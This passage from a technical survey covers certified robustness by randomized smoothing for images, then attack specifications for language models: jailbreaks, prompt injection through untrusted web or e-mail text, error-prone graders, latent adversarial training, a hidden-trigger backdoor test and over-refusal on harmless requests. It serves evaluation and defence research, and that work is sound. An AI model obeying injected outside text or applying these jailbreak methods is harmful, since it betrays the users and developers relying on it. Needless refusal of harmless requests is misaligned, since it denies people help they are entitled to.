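The theorem also requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going from x to x′ through x̂ is never shorter than going directly. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not meet this requirement. The bird-or-bicycle contest does not use a distance, so the theorem does not show how much abstaining would have helped its defenders.

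## Proofs of robustness for wider attack spaces

Certificates are especially valuable in a wide attack space, where a search for errors can miss many of them. But the usual method, which bounds a network's outputs layer by layer, becomes too loose or too slow on large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. Researchers have extended it from norm balls to rotation, blurring and other changes.

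### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. For an image x, g(x) is the class that f most often assigns to noisy copies of x. The noise added to each pixel value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

1. Make some copies of x and add fresh noise to each.
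2. Run f on the copies and take the most common answer.
3. Run f on a larger second batch of noisy copies. From the vote count, compute a number p such that the chosen class has a true probability of at least p, with a small chance of error, such as 0.1%.
4. If p is above 1/2, certify that g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance R of x. Otherwise abstain.

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64.

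To prove this, suppose an attacker moves the image by δ. The defender knows only that f gives the chosen class to at least a share p of the noisy copies around x. Among all classifiers that fit this fact, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, its share of votes for the chosen class is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

In the example, a move of 0.5 leaves at least 61% of the votes, and a move of 0.64 leaves 50%. No proof that uses only p and the noise can certify a larger region, because the flat classifier changes its answer just beyond R.

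The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if 100 copies all agree, p is only about 0.933 at an error rate of 0.1%, so R cannot exceed 1.5σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit is about 3.8σ.

The table gives the results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g classifies correctly and certifies at the stated radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
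|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

No other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet images at the time. The method needs a base classifier f that stays accurate under noise, so defenders usually train f on noisy images. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image.

### Noise on the angle

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees usually takes it far outside these balls. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore add the noise to the settings of a transformation A instead of the pixels. The smoothed classifier rotates the image by many random angles and takes a vote. If settings simply add up, so that

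A( A(x, γ), β ) = A(x, γ + β)

then the same proof works, and R comes out in degrees. With σ = 30° and p = 0.9, it would be about 38°.

Rotating a digital image twice by 15° gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30°. After a rotation, the new pixels fall between the old ones, so the program sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the nearest old ones. Rotating twice repeats this averaging, and rotating the image back does not undo it. The random rotations of an attacked image are therefore not the same pictures as the random rotations of the original, and the proof no longer holds.

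Fischer and colleagues account for the interpolation error, A(A(x, γ), β) − A(x, γ + β), by bounding its length. They then use ordinary smoothing to make the classifier inside the vote robust to any pixel change within that bound. This takes a lot of computation. On ImageNet, each of 50 random rotations needs its own vote over 2,500 noisy copies, so certifying one image takes 125,000 runs of the network and about 100 seconds.

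For rotations of up to 30°, they certified 85% of MNIST digits, 25% of CIFAR-10 images and 50% of images from a ten-class version of ImageNet. On the full ImageNet they reached 16% at best. Both ImageNet certificates formally hold only against an attacker who picks angles at random, because bounding the error over every angle took too long and the researchers tried ten random angles instead. Certificates also depend on the code that computes them, and the researchers had to correct their published figures after finding a bug in theirs.

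Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, produced ImageNet certificates that hold for every angle in the range. They first separate out the transformations that cause no interpolation error. Blurring twice equals blurring once by a larger amount, for example, and brightness, contrast and whole-pixel shifts also combine neatly. Smoothing over the settings works directly for these. For rotation and scaling, they go back to noise on the pixels:

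1. Rotate the image to a few hundred evenly spaced angles.
2. Prove a bound M on how far, in ℓ2 distance, the image at any angle in the range can be from the nearest of these pictures.
3. Use ordinary smoothing to certify a ball of radius R around each picture.
4. If every R exceeds M, the balls cover all the angles in between.

The table shows results on 500 test images from each dataset. The last two columns give accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest attacks tried.

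| Change | Certified, CIFAR-10 | Certified, ImageNet | Smoothed network, attacked | Undefended network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 87.0% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 82.4% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 58.8% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% and ℓ2 noise of 0.05 | 55.2% | 26.6% | 36.4% | 14.0% |

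The smoothed network's robust accuracy under rotation lies between 30.4% and 37.8%. The undefended network has only an upper bound, 37.0%. Under scaling, the undefended network did better against the attacks than the smoothed one. An attack that varies only the angle or the scale can try nearly every value, so it probably finds most of the errors. Smoothing therefore seems to have reduced accuracy for little gain against rotation and scaling. The smoothed network does much better than the undefended one when the attacker can change brightness and contrast together.

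The certificate covers only the rotation the formula describes, with one method of averaging pixels and everything outside a central circle painted black. Tilting a camera does not produce exactly these images. Li and colleagues added the small ℓ2 allowance in the last row to cover attackers who perform the transformation imprecisely. *GSmooth* (2022) notes more broadly that both smoothing methods handle only simple transformations whose mathematics is easy to analyse.

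### Certificates from a generative model

Fog and snow have no simple formula, but a generator can learn them from pairs of images, as Wong and Kolter showed. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, put such a generator inside the specification. They join it to the classifier to make one long network, which takes a code z and returns a class. The statement to prove is then an ordinary one about a ball:

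for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ, the classifier gives the correct label of x to the image generated from x and z

The generator's last layer is hard to verify because it uses an S-shaped function to keep each pixel between 0 and 1, and many verification tools handle only functions made of straight pieces. Wu and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines and try to prove the statement for this looser version. If the proof works, it also holds for the real network. If the tool finds a counterexample, the program checks whether the real network also fails on it. If not, the program tightens the lines around that point and tries again.

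They applied this to the first 100 test images that each classifier got right. The classifiers had ordinary training.

| Learned change | Certified at δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

These networks are small, and a given value of δ does not correspond to a fixed number of degrees or metres of visibility, because each generator scales its codes differently. Such problems have since become a standard test for verification tools. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a set built from the MNIST shear generator.

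If the generator is inaccurate, the proof remains valid but covers the wrong images. A generator trained without images of thick fog will not produce any, so a classifier certified on its output may fail on real images of thick fog. A generator can also produce fog so thick that nobody could recognise the object, in which case a successful proof would show that the classifier keeps a label that no longer applies.

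Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator, but reply that a failed proof yields an image, which a person can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This helps only when the proof fails. A generator that produces too narrow a range of images makes the proof easier, and nothing in the result would show this. A better safeguard is to test the generator on real altered images it has not seen, as Wong and Kolter proposed.

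### Certificates from a formal language

Some requirements can be written down exactly, but they refer to quantities that the network doesn't take as input. A rule for a car's steering controller might limit how many metres the car can drift from the middle of the road. But the network's input is a list of rescaled numbers, and verification tools work with those numbers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this mismatch the embedding gap. Malware detectors have a similar gap between programs and feature vectors.

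*Vehicle* (2024) is a language for closing the gap. The user writes the requirement in real units, together with the function that converts them into network inputs. Suppose that function maps positions from −4 to 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1. A limit of 1 metre either side of the centre then becomes the interval from 0.375 to 0.625. Vehicle makes such translations automatically and produces versions of the requirement for training, for a verification tool and for a theorem prover. The full argument has three stages:

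1. The verification tool proves a property of the network's raw inputs and outputs.
2. The conversion functions turn this into a property in metres.
3. The theorem prover uses it to prove that the whole program, including the ordinary code around the network, behaves safely.

This kind of proof does not depend on a norm or a starting input, but it requires a property that someone can state as a formula, such as distance from the middle of the road. "Still looks like a stop sign" is not such a property, so the user would again need a learned model for it. The proof applies to the deployed car only if it uses the same conversion function as the car.

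### Randomized Manifold Smoothing

A recent method takes its attack space from the data around each input, with no formula and no generator. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, look up the 500 training images nearest to x. They find the directions u₁, u₂, … in which these neighbours vary, and the variance λⱼ in each. They then add noise only in those directions, with standard deviation σ√λⱼ, and take the usual vote. With r = σΦ⁻¹(p), the certified region is an ellipsoid:

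{ x + v₁√λ₁ u₁ + v₂√λ₂ u₂ + … : ‖v‖ ≤ r }

It reaches far in directions where similar images differ a lot, and not at all in directions where they do not differ.

The main test uses CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and a network that detects whether the person is smiling. At σ = 0.5, the new method certified 92% of 100 test images correctly, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing, but this comparison considerably overstates the new method's advantage.

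The two kinds of noise differ in size at the same σ. At σ = 0.5, ordinary noise has a typical ℓ2 length of 194, while the new noise has a typical length of about 30. Niazi and colleagues ran a fairer test in their appendix by matching the lengths.

| Noise | Typical length at σ = 0.5 | Certified at σ = 0.5 | Certified at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions, same σ | 194 | 45% | 45% |
| All directions, same length | 30 | 80% | 47% |
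| Neighbours' directions, equal in each | 30 | 89% | 82% |
| Neighbours' directions, scaled by variance | 30 | 91% | 86% |

Matching the length reduces the gap at σ = 0.5 from 46 points to 11. Most of the remaining gap comes from restricting the noise to the neighbours' directions, and scaling by variance adds only two to four points.

The 45% is also a misleading baseline. With so much noise, the network predicted "not smiling" nearly every time, and it scored 45% because about that share of the people were not smiling. It never abstained, and its average radius was the largest that 100 votes allow. Niazi and colleagues also did not retrain any network for smoothing, which disadvantages the ordinary method because it needs a classifier that can handle noise in every direction.

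The certified regions also differ. Ordinary smoothing certifies a ball in all 150,528 dimensions of the image. The ellipsoid extends in at most 500 dimensions and has zero width in the rest, so an attacker who slightly brightens one pixel will normally leave it. Niazi and colleagues say they aim for robustness to natural variation. The certificate also applies only if the noise keeps the shape computed for x, which is a further problem against attackers. A defender who receives an altered image would look up that image's neighbours and get noise of a different shape, and therefore use a different classifier that the certificate does not cover.

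Even for natural variation, the region may include images that should have a different label from the original. The neighbours of a smiling face can include faces that are not smiling. The researchers' examples of the new noise show altered smiles and mouths opening or closing, and some of these changes could alter the correct answer in a test of smile detection. Certified accuracy compares the prediction only with the original photograph's label, so a classifier that missed such a change would be scored as correct.

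### The dispute over what certificates secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They point out that a certified radius is a distance within which the model's answer does not change, although researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has already pushed an image deep into the wrong class, the wrong answer can be certified. Their example is a classifier that assigns 75% probability to one class whatever the input. Its answer is certified for every input but carries no information about any of them, much like that of the smile detector under heavy noise.

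Their objection applies to interpreting a certificate on an input of unknown origin. It does not affect certified accuracy on a test set, where the starting images are clean and the labels known. A certificate on a received image can also still be informative. Suppose the attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.64. The original lies within that radius, so the attack did not change the model's answer. A certified adversarial example can arise only if the model was already wrong about the original or the attacker moved the image further than the radius. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker with a known limit, but real attackers rarely have one.

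A certificate in one norm guarantees little robustness in another. In d dimensions, an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. For a standard ImageNet picture, √d is about 388, so a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.33/255. Even the radius of 3 that Cohen and colleagues certified for 12% of images covers only about 2/255, half the usual ImageNet limit. Publishing certificates can also help attackers, because they can avoid searching within the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

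The earlier paper *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) treats robustness to small perturbations as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and argues that certification ends the cycle in which each new defence is broken by a new attack. However, certification ends this cycle only for attacks inside the certified set. Song and colleagues fooled certified digit classifiers with images generated from scratch, which lie outside that set.

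Cullen and colleagues concede that a partial guarantee is an improvement, but they predict that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other protections. They support this prediction mainly by analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical method of protecting personal data, where formal promises can turn into advertising. Researchers in that field have begun to study what users think such promises mean, and Cullen and colleagues want similar studies of certificates.

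## Attack specifications for language models

A language model takes a text, called a prompt, and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, but a prompt usually has many acceptable replies and many unacceptable ones. No formula reliably measures how much two prompts differ in meaning, either. Almost every part of an attack specification therefore needs a new definition.

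Most of the research concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to withhold. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a threat model for them with three components: a distribution over the harmful goals an attacker might have, a criterion s that decides whether a reply achieves the goal, and the conditions, such as what the attacker knows and can spend. With f for the model and P for the goal, the attack succeeds if

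s( f(x′), P ) = 1 for some prompt x′ the attacker may submit

The criterion applies to the reply, so it doesn't matter whether x′ resembles any other prompt. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with image robustness. A classifier has to keep the same label when its input changes slightly, whereas a safe language model has to avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. s is an ideal that nobody can compute, so in practice researchers replace it with a grader, usually another language model.

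### Four attack spaces for text

The closest relative of the norm ball limits the number of tokens that the attacker may change:

T(x) = { x′ : x′ differs from x in at most k tokens }

For a prompt of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this set contains about 5 million prompts with one token changed and 12 trillion with two. Gradients help less than they do with images, because a token cannot change by a small amount. As with a norm ball, staying within the limit does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same. Deleting "not" from a film review can reverse its correct label, while rewriting the review completely may leave the label unchanged. Training within a limit can still protect against attacks outside it. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from Fu and colleagues that training on added strings of one length protects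 against longer strings, whose length grows with the square of the training length.

A second attack space contains every paraphrase that people would say means the same as x. It covers much more of what real users write. Hu and colleagues report that adversarially trained models still fail on simple rewordings. However, people have to judge which texts mean the same, and they may disagree about pairs such as "a cheap film" and "an inexpensive film".

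For an assistant that reads web pages or e-mail, researchers can instead limit where the attacker writes. If u is the user's request and d is text from outside, then

T(u, d) = { (u, d′) : d′ is any text an outsider could put in the data }

An attacker may control a web page that the assistant reads, but not the user's request. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) notes that success is often easy to define for such attacks, for instance as the assistant sending an e-mail that nobody authorised. However, outside text may also legitimately change what the assistant should do. If a colleague's e-mail moves a meeting to three o'clock, the assistant should use the new time. The specification therefore has to state which actions outside text may influence.

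The widest attack space is the set of all prompts. Like the spammer's set of working advertisements, it doesn't depend on a starting input. It excludes attacks that train the model further, which Rando and colleagues count among the new threats, but it includes trivial cases, such as prompts containing harmful text that the model repeats. The reply contains nothing new to the attacker, but a grader given only the reply may count it as a successful attack.

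The table applies the four tests of a specification to these spaces.

| Attack space | Includes real attacks | Right answer unchanged | Allows search | Third party can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most k tokens changed | Few | Often not | In part | The limit, by computer |
| Paraphrases | More | Usually | In part, with a model that proposes wordings | Only with people |
| Text in untrusted data | Most attacks by outsiders, none by users | Only for actions that outside text must never cause | In part, since the attacker may not see the intermediate steps | By computer, in a simulated workplace |
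| Any prompt | All that use text alone | Not required, because the criterion applies to the reply | Poorly | Only with a reliable grader |

Untrusted data comes out best on checking, though Rando and colleagues point out that realistic simulated workplaces are expensive to extend to new tasks.

### Graders that err

Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. Precision is the share of the replies it flags that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that it flags. Together they determine how far the reported figure is from the truth:

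reported success rate = true success rate × recall / precision

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared graders with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had similar or better precision (0.81 to 0.94) but lower recall (0.06 to 0.65). If half of all replies were harmful, the classifier would report an attack success rate of 58%, while a chat model with a recall of 0.06 and a precision of 0.9 would report about 3%.

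Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision. This corrects for false alarms but not for misses, so if the grader's recall is 0.06, the corrected rate would still be only 6% of the true rate. A full correction also divides by recall.

Grader precision also varies from one attack to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT, a widely used grader, had flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of these, or 22%, to be harmful (the paper swaps this percentage with its complement). On a balanced subset, four other graders did little better than chance. Because StrongREJECT had flagged every reply, the sample was hard to grade and lacked the obvious refusals that make up most replies, so graders should be more accurate on ordinary test output. The result still matters because flagged replies are the ones counted as successful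 attacks.

False alarms accumulate when an attack generates many replies. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of a hundred such replies. In one of the study's comparisons, an attack that relies on mass sampling had the highest success rate before correction for precision and the lowest afterward. Having graders vote did not solve the problem, because they were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong.

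### Whether to narrow the problem again

Rando and colleagues argue that researchers never solved small-perturbation robustness and have now moved on to problems that are harder to define and to solve. The problems are harder to define because "harmful" has no formal meaning and attackers may submit any input, so there is no common limit under which to compare defences. They are harder to solve because an attack has no exact loss to maximise. Gradient attacks outperformed people on images, but when Rando and colleagues wrote, the best attacks on language models still often came from human experts. Defenders therefore lacked a strong automatic attack to train against. They also couldn't certify robustness, because a certificate needs a bounded set of inputs and nobody had defined one.

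Evaluation is harder partly because of the graders. In the extreme case, a defence could block replies using the tester's own grader and score as perfectly safe by definition. A model that refuses everything is also safe, so testers have to measure usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Later results have supported the warning about weak evaluations. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated twelve recent defences, with success rates above 90%.

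Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar diagnosis in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They propose separating robustness from the question of what a model ought to do. Some benchmarks, for example, count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure even for models that were never designed to refuse it, so the resulting scores mix design choices with weakness under attack.

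One proposal is to test a single harm that a program can recognise, such as the use of slurs. Another is to train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Testers can then check whether an attack worked by comparing two strings. They also know that a successful prompt exists, so if a search doesn't find one, the search method is inadequate. Image researchers had a similar check, because an attack with no limit on its changes to an image should always succeed. Automated attacks on language models often failed even without a limit.

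Schwinn and colleagues also ask for open models, fixed versions and shared test code. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) supplies some of this, with common implementations of 12 attacks and 13 graders.

The best reason to resist simplifying the problem to make progress measurable is that the norm ball did the same for images, and networks that did well on it failed when the colours or the weather changed. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this objection and add that people found the weakness to rewording by working on real models, not through a benchmark. Testing the model alone also leaves out the input filters, output filters and account monitoring that surround it in deployed systems, and filters have given some of the more encouraging results. Filters have more information to use here than they did with images, because a second model can inspect the meaning of a harmful reply, while a wrong image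 label looks like any other label.

Researchers can also choose which harms to study based on convenience. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a benchmark restricted to the 41 kinds of request that graders handle most consistently, and this restriction raises the graders' average accuracy to 70%. If subtle propaganda is harder to grade than explicit violence, such a benchmark will tend to leave out the propaganda.

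Some researchers reply that jailbreaks are a simpler problem than attacks on classifiers. A classifier must assign the right label to each input, while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the input. Rando and colleagues doubt this, because the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many forms, and whether one reply is harmful may depend on what the user has learned from other replies.

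The objections apply more strongly when researchers change the attacker's goal than when they only narrow the attack space. If the goal stays the same, a failure on a restricted set of prompts is still a real failure, because an attacker who can send any prompt can send those too. The norm ball lacked this property because it includes changes that attackers using stickers or malware may be unable to make. If the goal changes, as in the hidden-key test, a model's failure doesn't show whether it would give harmful replies. That test is useful for comparing search algorithms but poorly suited to ranking defences. In line with this distinction, Rando and colleagues suggest that papers state whether they aim to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge them accordingly.

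### Training on perturbed activations

Nobody can list the prompts that might make a model misbehave, but every prompt acts through the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, therefore perturbed the activations during training instead of the input. Let h be the layers up to a chosen point and g the layers after it. Latent adversarial training solves

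minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max of L( g( h(x) + δ ), y ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

PGD can search this ball because activations, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts. An attacker cannot change activations directly, so the ball does not describe the attacker's actual options. Casper and colleagues chose it because later layers represent concepts more compactly than raw input does, so one perturbation there might correspond to many different inputs.

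The substitution is inexact because some activations in the ball correspond to no possible input, and a real attack may produce activations outside it. Casper and colleagues found the ball's size, ε, hard to interpret and the results sensitive to the choice of layer. They chose the layer partly by its robust performance, which a defender cannot measure directly for an attack nobody has seen.

One study tested latent training on ImageNet against 18 attack types from the unforeseen-attack benchmark of Kaufmann and colleagues. Across the whole trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images, latent training improved on the starting network by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage was only 1.1% on misleading passages written by people. Under some settings, the training strengthened backdoors already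 planted in a language model. The study did not test jailbreaks.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a targeted attack on the model's internal activations during training. The attack looks for the perturbation that makes a particular harmful reply most likely, and the model learns to refuse despite it. The attack perturbs four layers at once, as well as the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. Across six kinds of test, including plain harmful requests, success rates against Llama-3-8B fell from 8.6–48.8% to 0–6.8%, compared with 0–14.3% after ordinary refusal training. The true rates may be lower, because manual checks suggested that, in some cases, most of the successes the grader counted were false alarms. On an older model, the method needed over 700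 times fewer passes through the network than training on prompts found by search.

Hu and colleagues later tested latent training on Llama-3-8B against other attacks. The table gives success rates for three of their five attacks and for an attacker who can try all five. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that overcautious models tend to refuse.

| Training | Gradient search | Rewriting by a second model | Generated prompts | Any of five attacks | Harmless requests answered |
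|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Training on generated prompts | 20% | 13% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Generated prompts and perturbed embeddings | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Latent training protected well against two familiar attacks but hardly at all against the generated prompts, so its union robustness was 6%. It also made the model much less likely to answer harmless requests. This effect had barely appeared on Sheshadri and colleagues' own set of harmless requests, where compliance fell only from 100% to 99.8%.

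The last row is Hu and colleagues' method. A generator that models prompts and replies together supplies varied training prompts, and the method perturbs each prompt's embeddings to cover nearby inputs. The two parts protect against different attacks, as the third row shows. The fourth column overstates the method's robustness, because the training prompts came from the same technique as the attack in that column. A new type of attack would be a fairer test. All these scores come from StrongREJECT, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that when this grader flagged a reply as harmful, people usually rated it harmless.

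Work in 2026 has mostly tried to explain this kind of training or make it more efficient. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses why perturbing embeddings can protect against real prompts, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) avoids updating all the model's parameters. Neither provides the missing description of the input space.

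### Budgets in place of distance

When any prompt is allowed, it is natural to limit the attacker's effort with a budget. As with norm balls, a larger budget allows everything a smaller one does. A tester can therefore plot attack success against the budget, much as image researchers plot it against the norm ball's radius, ε.

The simplest budget is a number of queries. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

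1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack's success rate means little without n, the number of attempts per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues compare ignoring n to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three. Even models with equal failure rates on a single attempt can differ greatly over many attempts. Suppose one model fails 10% of the time on each harmful goal, while another always fails on 10% of the goals and never on the rest. After one attempt per goal, both have failed on about 10% of goals. After 50 attempts per goal, the first has failed at least once on 99.5% of goals, and the second still on only 10%.

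Papers in 2026 still typically report success within a fixed number of queries, but the number varies widely. Ehghaghi and colleagues allow ten, while one attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. AdversariaLLM also records time and computation.

Queries also differ in how much computation they require, so Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and computing gradients takes about 4NL more. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs, to process 250 tokens. Their main measure is the average computation per goal at which an attack first succeeds on half the goals. It resembles the work factor in computer security, which is the effort needed to break a system. The table gives this measure in TFLOPs for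 two families of open models.

| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting by a second model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (8B), before safety training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, trained on example replies | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, then trained on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3, then trained on checkable tasks | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
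| Qwen2.5, 7B parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

Breaking the larger Qwen model takes 20 times as much compute as breaking the smaller one with gradient search, but less than three times as much with templates. An attacker will choose the method that works with the least compute, so the lowest figure in each row matters most. For Tulu 3, that figure fell by half between the first stage of safety training and the last. A version of another model with dedicated safety training took somewhat more compute to break than the original with the two less compute-intensive attacks. Gradient search never reached half the goals on the original, but it did on the safety-trained version, at 189 TFLOPs.

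The ranking of these figures is more reliable than their size. By the paper's own formula, one reading by the grader takes about 32 TFLOPs, more than several of the totals. The grader is also a general chat model, and Gao found that graders of this kind have erratic recall. A false alarm ends an attack early, which understates the compute the attack needs, while a miss overstates it.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, instead of seeking perfect robustness. The models in their study are still very cheap to attack. Each run covered 200 goals with up to ten queries per goal, and took at most one hour on a single graphics processor for the cheaper attacks and ten hours for gradient search. At an illustrative $2 an hour, this is at most 1 cent per goal for the cheaper attacks and 10 cents for gradient search. A twentyfold increase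 in computation would deter very few attackers at these prices.

Measuring an attack by its computation also leaves out human labour. Templates need little computation because somebody has already spent time inventing them, and an expert who finds an attack by hand may use almost none. A budget in money could include wages, but it would have to separate the cost of finding an attack from the cost of repeating it. If an expert spends $5,000 finding a prompt that then works for 10,000 people, the cost of finding it is 50 cents per person. Any measured cost is only an upper bound on what an attacker needs to spend, because somebody may later find a cheaper method.
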